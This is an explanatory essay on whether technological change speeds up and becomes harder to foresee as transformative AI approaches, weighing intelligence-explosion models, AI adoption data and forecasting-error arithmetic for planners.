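# Whether the world becomes faster-changing and harder to understand as transformative AI approaches, and what that means for planning

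## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people who think about its arrival expect the years before it to be unusual ones. Technology will change faster than it does now, they think, forecasts will go out of date sooner, and even well-informed people will struggle to say what is going on. They draw practical conclusions from this, for instance that a ministry or a research group should not tie itself to a detailed ten-year programme. In full, the reasoning has five steps:

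1. Technological change speeds up as transformative AI approaches.
2. Faster change shortens the time over which anyone can foresee the future.
3. The present also becomes harder to understand.
4. People and institutions do not speed up to match.
5. So actors should plan differently from the way they plan in ordinary times.

These steps are less closely linked than a numbered list suggests. Someone can accept that technology is speeding up but deny that foresight shortens, because some fast processes follow very regular curves. The present could also become harder to understand without any acceleration, for example because of a flood of propaganda.

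The argument depends heavily on the claim that people and institutions adapt more slowly than the world changes. If parliaments, companies and laboratories all worked five times faster in a world that changed five times faster, a forecast that used to last five years would last only one. But in that year they would run as many experiments, hold as many meetings and pass as many laws as they used to in five, so nobody would need a new way of planning.

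"Plan differently" is vague too. It could mean starting sooner, committing to less or watching more closely, and these compete for the same money. Jack Clark describes one version in *Import AI 473*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. He summarizes a paper in which RAND, an American policy institute, advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the route to superintelligence is unknown. Since that advice rests on not knowing the route, it would be just as good or bad if the route were slow.

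### Definitions

"Transformative AI" is a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used it to explain what the organization intended to work on, and defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers misunderstand the definition. The threshold is very high, and AI that only created a profitable new industry would not meet it.

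*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises a different difficulty, which is that it is far from obvious how Karnofsky's examples would lead to change on the scale of the industrial revolution. These examples include systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs and systems that make major contributions to science. Karnofsky also defines transformative AI by its effects, so observers can be sure that AI was transformative only once those effects have arrived. Until then, it is hard to judge how close transformative AI is.

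An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI does much of the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up sharply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this as a possible result of a feedback loop under certain conditions, and works out the mathematics of the most extreme cases. In some of them, growth has a vertical asymptote, meaning the curve would reach infinity at a definite date. In others, growth is faster than exponential but has no such date. The paper finds the asymptote harder to reach than recent economic models implied, and treats the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes, as pivotal. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* shows how much that time can vary. If better software is enough, one turn takes as long as training a new model. If the loop has to include chip production, someone must first build new factories. Planners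 could therefore have much more time in some intelligence explosions than in others.

Ordinary AI could transform the economy by spreading through it slowly, without an intelligence explosion. But people who expect very rapid change mostly expect it to come from such an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

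The *planning horizon* is how far ahead, in calendar time, someone can make a plan that is still likely to fit the world when it is carried out. It differs from plan to plan. A city can probably plan a reservoir fifty years ahead, while a regulator writing rules for one kind of AI model may have a year or two. The planning horizon can be longer than the range of a good forecast, because a plan that works in many different futures can still be useful after the forecast behind it stops being accurate.

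*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties to a decision cannot agree on how the world works or on how likely the possible outcomes are. Fire insurers face only ordinary uncertainty, because they all know roughly how many houses will burn this year, even though they do not know which ones.

### Fast, unpredictable and confusing

*Fast*, *unpredictable* and *confusing* mean different things, though writers on this subject tend to treat them as near-synonyms. *Fast* describes how much changes in a year. *Unpredictable* describes how wrong informed people are about the future, and *confusing* describes how wrong they are about the present. Familiar cases show that one can occur without the others.

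Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Few things in economic history have grown that fast, yet for decades this growth was among the most predictable trends in technology. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the progress of hardware as "amazingly steady". A company could design a product for chips that did not exist yet and expect them to become available.

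Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the same hardware curve to forecast when machines would surpass human intelligence, but he could say only that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. A regular curve gives a date only to someone who knows how much computing power is needed. He describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case, Vinge wrote, hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, a gap of a thousand takes twenty years to close and a gap of ten billion takes about sixty-six. The participants could all accept the same curve and still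 be deeply uncertain about what it meant, because they disagreed about how brains work.

Next month's weather is the opposite case. People cannot say whether it will rain on November 14, even though they can see today's weather perfectly well. The weather also isn't changing fast in any interesting sense, since this November will look much like other Novembers.

A financial crisis is confusing while it lasts. A bank's treasurer may have every price feed and newspaper in front of her and still be unable to tell which of the firms she trades with are solvent. The facts are in other people's ledgers, and historians will later assemble them into a fairly clear story, but she needs them this afternoon. The losses themselves may have built up slowly over years.

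The remedies differ accordingly. If change is fast but regular, the remedy is to start early, and it is safe to commit to a date. If the future is unpredictable but the present is easy to read, it makes sense to hold reserves and wait, because people will recognise the event when it comes. Waiting works badly in a confusing world, because a government that intends to act as soon as it sees a danger will not act if it cannot recognise the danger.

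"Fast" can describe different kinds of change. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes technical acceleration, such as quicker transport or computation, from the acceleration of social change, in which practices, expectations and relationships change more often. Faster processors that alter nobody's habits do not speed up social change. For most plans, the pace of social change is what matters, and Rosa admits that it is much harder to measure than technical acceleration.

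### Where the idea comes from

The idea that progress was heading for a break predates Vinge. He quotes the mathematician Stan Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann speaking of "ever accelerating progress" that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. He also quotes I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

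Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, while Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as essential. He argued that once such intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent successors on a still shorter time scale, and the world will reach "a point where our models must be discarded". He expected change to become both faster and less predictable, but the two have different causes. Vinge distinguished a human-like mind running very fast from a mind of a higher kind, and doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. The future becomes hard to foresee mainly because of minds of the higher kind, and speed only makes this happen sooner.

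He also described the years leading up to transformative AI, which are the years the planning argument is about. He reported that science-fiction writers had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead but now ran into "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner. Radical ideas used to take decades to enter the culture, and it now seemed to him to take more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. This is thin evidence of acceleration because it is one novelist's impression of his trade.

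His forecast about how the idea would be received has held up better. He expected talk of the singularity to become commonplace, and the event itself to come as a surprise anyway. The word is now common, but the people who use it disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that AI leaders use the word in the present tense. It also notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, so AI does not yet improve itself with minimal human guidance.

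By 2007 "singularity" had several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely |
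| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Predicting such a mind takes one at least as smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement, and the ascent is very rapid |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will look like contradicts both of the other schools. One holds that nobody can predict what such minds will do, and the other holds that progress will be faster than the old curve predicts.

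The five-step argument is open to the same confusion, because it is easy to take acceleration from one school and unpredictability from another. If the curves really were smooth enough to date the arrival of AI, faster change would not have made the future harder to predict. The event-horizon claim is also about the time *after* smarter-than-human minds exist, so it does not by itself imply that the decade before will be hard to predict. Some things may even become clearer as AI approaches, as the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of "nearsightedness" about distant threats implies. The strong claim goes too far even for the period it covers. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can predict without playing at its level, but an amateur playing Deep Blue can still be quite sure of losing.

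The German philosopher Hermann Lübbe made a version of the argument that does not depend on AI. He coined the word *Gegenwartsschrumpfung*, the contraction of the present, and in *Die Nähe des Unbekannten* ("The Nearness of the Unknown", 1995) defined it as a shrinking of the time for which people can count on roughly constant conditions of life, production and work. That length of time is very nearly the same as the planning horizon.

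Lübbe's example is a new university at Dortmund in the late 1960s, an investment of about a billion marks. The architects advised a compact campus on open land outside the city, where scholars would run into each other between buildings. After the first 120 million had been spent on construction, the experts changed their theory and decided that the institutes should fill gaps between city buildings, close to business and civic life. The finished blocks were now an administrative mistake. Lübbe claimed that older, less dynamic societies did not make mistakes of this sort. He gave no evidence for that, and the Dortmund plan became outdated more because planners changed their minds than because of any new technology.

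Lübbe also had an argument of principle, which he credited to Karl Popper. People cannot know now what they will learn later, or they would know it already, so the more a society's future depends on new knowledge, the less anyone can predict it. In *Wissenschaftlich-technischer Fortschritt und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung*, a later essay on scientific progress and social responsibility, he accepted that people may know a good deal about the future of population or climate, but held that the unknown future still moves ever closer to the present. The argument shows less than he wanted, because it rules out only foreknowledge of particular discoveries. Totals and trends can be predictable even when the discoveries behind them are not. Moore's law held for decades, although nobody could have listed in advance the inventions that would sustain it.

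Lübbe also touched on the other steps. He said that individuals and institutions can absorb novelty only so fast, and cited car buyers in Japan who no longer knew which model was the newest because designs changed too quickly. He also noticed that people were planning further ahead even as the future became harder to foresee. For example, pocket diaries had covered a single year two decades earlier, but by the 1990s companies offered three-year ones.

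Rosa defined faster social change as a contraction of the present, meaning that past experience stops being a guide to action sooner than it used to. *Phenomenological reflections on the disorienting effects of social acceleration* connects this to confusion, arguing that the contraction wears away the certainties of everyday life. That claim is about whether people feel at home in their world, which is a separate question from whether they also make more errors about it. The question about errors matters more for planning.

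The most direct statement of the claim about AI is more modest than any of these. Daniel Kokotajlo begins *Relevant Pre-AGI Possibilities* (2020) by saying that people who reason about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and do the tasks people do) picture it arriving in a world like today's, although "almost everyone agrees" that the world will be importantly different by then. One commenter disagreed, expecting no great difference in ways that matter for strategy. Kokotajlo replied that he might have been overconfident, since he was generalising from people he had talked to, and that his bar for strategic relevance was rather low.

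The post lists 47 changes that might come first. Several are opposites. Computing hardware may improve dramatically or stagnate, and prediction tools may get much better or society may get worse at working out what is true. Another possible change is in which ways of influencing AI are most effective, which would undermine a long-range plan even if its forecast of the technology were right.

Kokotajlo called the list a brainstorm and his probabilities hasty guesses. He and a colleague, Asya Bergal, built a button that generated random futures from those probabilities, and some of the results looked so crazy to him that he once decided the probabilities must be too high. But even low probabilities can make at least one change likely. If each of the 47 changes had only a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance that none would happen is about 9%; at 10% each, it is under 1%. The changes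 are surely not independent, as Kokotajlo warned, and if they tend to occur together, the chance that none happens is higher. Still, on this reasoning the world would end up different even if change never sped up, because there are many possible changes and some years for them to happen in.

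## Whether change is speeding up

The first step of the argument is that technological change speeds up as transformative AI approaches. Some writers mean that change has been accelerating for generations and that AI will continue the trend, while others mean only that AI will cause an acceleration. The claim about the past is weaker than the forecast, because by the usual economic measures technological progress slowed after about 1970.

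### The record before AI

People have long believed that their own time changes faster than any before it. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg (2015), in *We live in times of great continuity*, recalls that "turbulence" was the fashionable word in the 1970s and "hyper-turbulence" in the 1980s. Each decade, people dismissed the previous one as stable, although they had called it turbulent at the time. His examples of continuity include buttoning shirts, which people have done for seven centuries, and driving cars with the same type of engine as a Model T Ford. He thinks the claim of rapid change persists because consultants sell help with change and chief executives collect bonuses for leading their firms through it.

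Mintzberg (1994) had made the underlying point two decades earlier in *That's not “turbulence,” Chicken Little, it's really opportunity*. He argued that it is as silly to call an environment permanently turbulent as to call it permanently stable, since every environment changes in some respects and stays the same in others. In the same issue of *Planning Review*, Robert Theobald announced a kind of turbulence unlike any in human history.

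Mintzberg's best example is an 1868 passage from *Scientific American*, which says that the previous fifty years had brought more material progress than all earlier generations put together. The writer had a fairly strong case, because the railway and the telegraph had both arrived within one lifetime. So people may be right when they feel that change is unusually fast. But they also report this feeling in slow decades, so it is poor evidence either way.

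Economists usually track technology through total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon found that US total factor productivity grew barely a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970. He argued that electricity, the car and running water changed daily life more than computers did.

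*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports estimates from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Moore's law has been very regular, but Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

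Vinge and Lübbe both wrote about accelerating change in the 1990s, in the middle of the period that Gordon found slow. They could still be right, because productivity statistics are a poor measure of how often people have to change their habits. But Gordon's finding leaves little support for a law that technology always accelerates. Anyone who expects acceleration now has to explain why the next few decades will differ from the last five. The usual explanation is that AI will enormously increase the supply of researchers.

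### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress, measured at the recent average pace, will probably happen in less than a decade.

They estimate that human research effort grows 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, would be needed to contribute as much to research as all running AI systems do, and estimate that it grows at least 25-fold a year. Each year, the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the available hardware could run about 25 times as many equally able copies as the year before.

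While AI effort is small, even this growth barely affects total research effort. Suppose human effort is 1 unit and AI effort, growing 25-fold a year, reaches 1 unit in some future year. AI effort would have been 0.0016 units two years earlier and 0.04 one year earlier, and it would be 25 one year later. Total effort would grow from about 1 to 2 in the year before AI matches human effort, and from 2 to 26 in the year after. This makes the argument hard to test in advance, because an economist who measured total research effort two years before that point would see nothing unusual.

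One estimate is that AI effort grows about 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual increases of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, because AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every eighteen years.

The figure of 25 is also shaky. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses prices to support the tenfold fall in running costs. Customers paid $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later could get a better model for about $0.04. But competition also lowers prices. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, separates the causes and conservatively credits hardware and algorithms with a fourfold fall in cost a year. Combined with growing investment in chips,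 that makes about tenfold growth a year in effective computing power. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cites a result by which halving a model's running cost takes four times as much progress in training, whereas the main text assumes twice as much. Using the footnote's result would reduce the figure of 25 to about 8.

None of this hurts the conclusion much, because the required growth is far lower. The authors use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

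growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β is positive because people find the easy ideas first. The values used for λ (0.75) and β (2.4) follow Bloom and colleagues. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology then grows 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

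Making technology grow ten times as fast requires a one-time jump in research effort of about 21.5 times, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. After that, effort has to keep growing 40% a year, because faster progress makes ideas harder to find much sooner. Together, the jump and ten years of this growth multiply research effort by about 620. Without the initial jump, effort would have to double roughly every year.

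In the paper's conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers just as training runs stop getting larger, and other improvements slow by about 30%. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade, and the equation then gives more than three hundred years' worth of progress. The scenario reaches this figure without an intelligence explosion driven by better software, which the paper gives about even odds.

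The conclusion therefore depends mainly on two other premises. One is that AI will match human researchers across most of research. The paper cites rapid gains on benchmarks, but acknowledges that benchmark tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real researchers choose their own problems and wait days for results. The other premise is that much more thinking will produce much more technology.

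The equation already includes diminishing returns, so they are a weaker objection to that premise than they seem. The exponents do come from a period in which research effort grew about twentyfold over some ninety years, and the paper applies them to growth of several hundredfold or more in ten years. Duplication might be much worse at that scale. But even if λ is only 0.25, with β lowered so that the equation still yields 1.25% a year for the past, a century of progress in a decade would take about a 290,000-fold increase in effort, well below ten million.

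Slow experiments are a more serious problem, because the equation assumes that research consists only of thinking. If a third of a project is spent on unavoidable waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond, unlimited thinking makes the project at most three times faster. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if such waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original project time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics. But they argue that AI systems could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that companies would have strong incentives to build more laboratories and run more experiments in parallel. To be cautious, they suppose that these obstacles raise the required research effort tenfold.

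That allowance is a guess, and it helps only where extra thinking can substitute for an experiment. The paper also notes that progress is an average over fields, so a century's worth could arrive even if medicine did not advance. This is correct, but it weakens the conclusion's implications for planning. A century's worth of progress mostly in mathematics and computer science could overturn a cybersecurity agency's plans within months and leave a hospital builder's largely intact.

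AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) were divided on a similar argument, that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about even odds of being broadly correct. But the median chance given to explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) was only 20%. The answers had hardly changed since 2016. However, they predate today's systems, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on other limits to progress, such as how quickly drug trials can run.

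### What the measurements show

AI ability is improving quickly, and the pace increased around 2024. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates their task time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reported in 2025 that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one.

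The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact rate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, give a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so results for the newest models are weak evidence of whether the growth rate has changed again.

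The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its figures up to September 2026 give about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rate went up once and then stayed roughly level. If a strong feedback loop were already running, the curve should keep getting steeper, and on this index it has not. But the index has no natural unit, so a steady rise in points could accompany exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do.

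Whether change is "accelerating" also depends on the scale used. If the task horizon keeps doubling every four months, its percentage growth is constant, but each doubling adds more hours than the last. A forecaster could reasonably call this steady, and a manager who finds that AI can now do a week's work instead of an hour's could call it acceleration. For planning, the number of jobs, products and rules the new ability affects matters more than which word is used.

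By that standard, change is much slower. In late 2025, business use of AI in the United States seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from a Census Bureau survey that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen one percentage point to 11%. Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found that use of generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Another survey found that the share of working-age adults using it at work every day rose only slightly, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later.

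Growth has since resumed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question throughout. The earlier 11% came from a different question and weighting, so it is not part of the same series. Half a percentage point a month is a solid pace for a business technology, but at that rate it would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms.

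Surveys that count any use of AI give much higher numbers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's training programme for small businesses. The survey found that 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the owners who used AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so the gap between using AI and reorganizing around it is more informative than the 86%.

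Studies of jobs and productivity find effects in some areas of work but not others. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase. How much software development appears to have sped up therefore depends on whether one measures coding activity, releases or downloads.

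### Why ability might spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this gap will last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish four processes, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of new AI methods, the innovation that turns them into products, the adoption of a product by a person or firm, and its diffusion through society. Diffusion of a sufficiently disruptive technology can require firms to reorganize and laws and social norms to change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades even if invention is quick.

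Some writers use factory electrification as a precedent for AI. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, about forty years after the first central power station. By analogy, a law firm that gives its staff a chatbot would gain much more by redesigning how it works, which is harder.

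Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds a distinction between deployment and diffusion. A developer can make a new ability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that is weak evidence of who uses it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. A majority of American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

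They also explain why adoption feels faster than it is. People who went online in the 1990s first had to wait for computers to become affordable, and they got used to the internet gradually. Someone who hears of a new AI tool today can have it immediately, so they must decide right then whether to bother. People mostly decide not to, but making so many decisions is tiring and makes adoption seem very fast.

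The example of the thinking models also shows that a single product release can remove a barrier that has lasted for most of a year. According to the same guide, their use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think. But a better model would do little about the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most, such as regulation and the need for many parties to change together. They mention American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

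Some critics accept that AI will diffuse slowly but reject the conclusions Narayanan and Kapoor draw from this. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that effects can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but a slow transformation would leave planners more time, however strange the result. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect profound effects, and compare AI to electricity.

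Another reply is that AI companies' revenue is growing, and customers seldom keep paying for tools they do not use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts revenue growth at the major AI companies at two- to threefold a year, which is very fast for an industry, though it starts from a small base. Mint put annual AI revenue at about $50 billion in late 2025. JPMorgan estimated that the investment in data centres planned at that time would need about $650 billion a year to pay off.

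Falling costs could also speed up the spread of AI, even without new frontier abilities. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs fall fourfold a year, an AI job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Firms that now have no use for the most expensive systems could then run them routinely. On this view, the effects of AI could keep accelerating for years after progress in the laboratories stopped. Laws and people's habits would still be obstacles to adopting cheap AI, and the most capable models may also need ever more computing power.

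The most important reply for the century-in-a-decade argument is that AI research need not wait for the rest of the economy. A hospital needs regulators, insurers and trained staff before it changes how it treats patients, but an AI company can give its own researchers a new model on the day it works. If AI speeds up AI research, AI capabilities could grow explosively while most firms were still learning how to use earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems' technical design. But they concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that if it is achieved, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

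A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion of the essay, says Narayanan would also change his assessment considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is second-hand, but it would be a sensible test of his view, because an assistant that needed no adaptation by its users would remove one of the barriers that he says remain even as AI becomes more capable.

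AI companies are a good place to look for early acceleration, because their staff build and understand the tools and have strong reasons to use them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research speed from AI. This was a self-assessment, and it doesn't rule out a smaller gain or short bursts of faster research. The result is good evidence that a strong feedback loop had not already started, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because if AI's research output grew 25-fold a year, it would be only a twenty-fifth of people's output a year before matching it.

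## Why faster change shortens foresight

The next step of the argument is that if technology does speed up, people will see less far ahead. The planning horizon differs from plan to plan, partly because some plans can tolerate more forecast error than others. Faster change could shorten foresight in at least four ways. All four concern foresight measured in calendar time, so they would matter little if people and institutions sped up by the same amount.

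### Uncertain growth rates

Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, so that x(t) = x₀e^(gt), and two forecasters disagree about the growth rate *g*. After *t* years the ratio between their forecasts is e^(Δg × t), where Δg is the difference between their rates. This ratio grows by the same factor every year.

Doubling times of four months and seven months are both published readings of METR's task time horizon. They look fairly close, but they soon lead to very different places:

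| Years ahead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8× | 3.3× | 2.4 |
| 2 | 64× | 11× | 5.9 |
| 3 | 512× | 35× | 14.5 |

If systems can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours, then in three years they would do tasks that take about four working years at the faster rate, or about fourteen weeks at the slower rate. An employer would need a different staffing plan for each.

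Speed matters because people usually disagree by more about a fast rate than about a slow one. If one forecaster expects a town's population to double every 40 years and another expects it to double every 70, they disagree by the same proportion as the two AI forecasters. But after three years the two population forecasts are only about 2% apart, and the gap would take 360 years to reach a factor of 14.5.

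There is some evidence that fast technologies really are harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, pretended to stand at various dates in the past, and forecast later costs from the earlier ones. Their model is simple. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If someone estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

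K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The τ comes from the shocks still to come, which no amount of past data would reveal. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend, and a longer record reduces it. With five yearly changes to go on, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies whose costs fell faster had larger shocks. On average, *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. With *m* = 5, the formula then implies that the typical forecast error stays below a factor of two for about nine years if a technology's cost falls about 10% a year, but for little more than one year if it falls about 40% a year. Individual technologies vary a good deal. Transistor costs fell about 40% a year but more steadily than average, so the typical error would have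 stayed below a factor of two for nearly three years.

This compares different technologies, though, and the argument is about what happens when the same technologies speed up. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect the relationship and offered two guesses to explain it. One is that faster improvement might amplify fluctuations, in which case acceleration should make forecasts worse. The other is that investors might accept more risk in return for faster progress, in which case it is less clear that acceleration from some other cause would have the same effect.

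Using several forecasting rules helps less than one would hope. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, which ties falling costs to time, with Wright's law, which ties them to the amount produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would have removed little of the error.

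An uncertain growth rate is much less of a problem for predicting when something will happen. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is 40 months at the faster AI rate and 70 months at the slower one, a difference of two and a half years. The corresponding difference for the town is 300 years. Faster growth therefore makes it harder to predict what the world will be like on a given date, but it narrows the range of dates on which a given level will be reached. This makes it a bigger problem for a budget office that needs to know staff costs in 2030 than for a regulator preparing for one particular AI ability, whenever it arrives.

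### Growth that feeds on itself

With exponential growth, the forecasters at least disagree about a fixed rate. The trouble is worse if the rate itself rises with the level, as it might if AI improved AI. The simplest curve of this kind is

x(t) = 1/(1 − at)

The growth rate at any moment is *a* times the current level, and the curve reaches infinity at t = 1/a. That happens in year 10 if *a* is 0.10 and in year 8 if *a* is 0.125. After four years the two paths are at 1.67 and 2, a factor of 1.2 apart. At year 7 they are at 3.3 and 8, a factor of 2.4, and at year 7.9 they are at 4.8 and 80, a factor of about 17. Two exponentials with constant growth rates of 10% and 12.5% would differ by only 22% at that point.

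Whether AI research could behave like this depends on its returns to research effort, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Once AI does all the research, better software means more research labour, but new ideas also get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if they are below 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so what had taken a year would take about five weeks. But the estimates rest on limited data, and the 90% range for one of them runs from 0.727 to 2.094, which includes both fading and accelerating progress.

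Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how a range like that affects the date of an explosion. They count from the point when AI does all the research and software doubles every 4.5 months. With returns spread over the range, there is about a 26% chance that returns are below 1 and no explosion happens. If returns are above 1, the median time to an explosion is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. Together, these figures imply about a 37% chance of an explosion within 17 months and about the same chance that it takes more than five years or never happens. Li and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration and warn against reading them as a forecast.

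A single date can't represent a spread that wide. A government that planned its programme around the 17-month median would be wrong by years in a large share of cases. The average doesn't help either, because returns only slightly above 1 give waits so long that the average in this model is infinite. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that the mean or median forecast may then be of little use to decision-makers.

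Genewein and colleagues explain why it is hard to settle the matter by measuring the growth rate early. The outcome depends on the difference between a force that speeds research up and one that slows it down, and both may be growing. If measurements put the first at 45 to 55% a year and the second at 40 to 50%, each estimate is fairly precise, but the difference could be anything from −5% to +15%. The forecaster wouldn't know whether it is positive or negative. Both forces may also change along the way.

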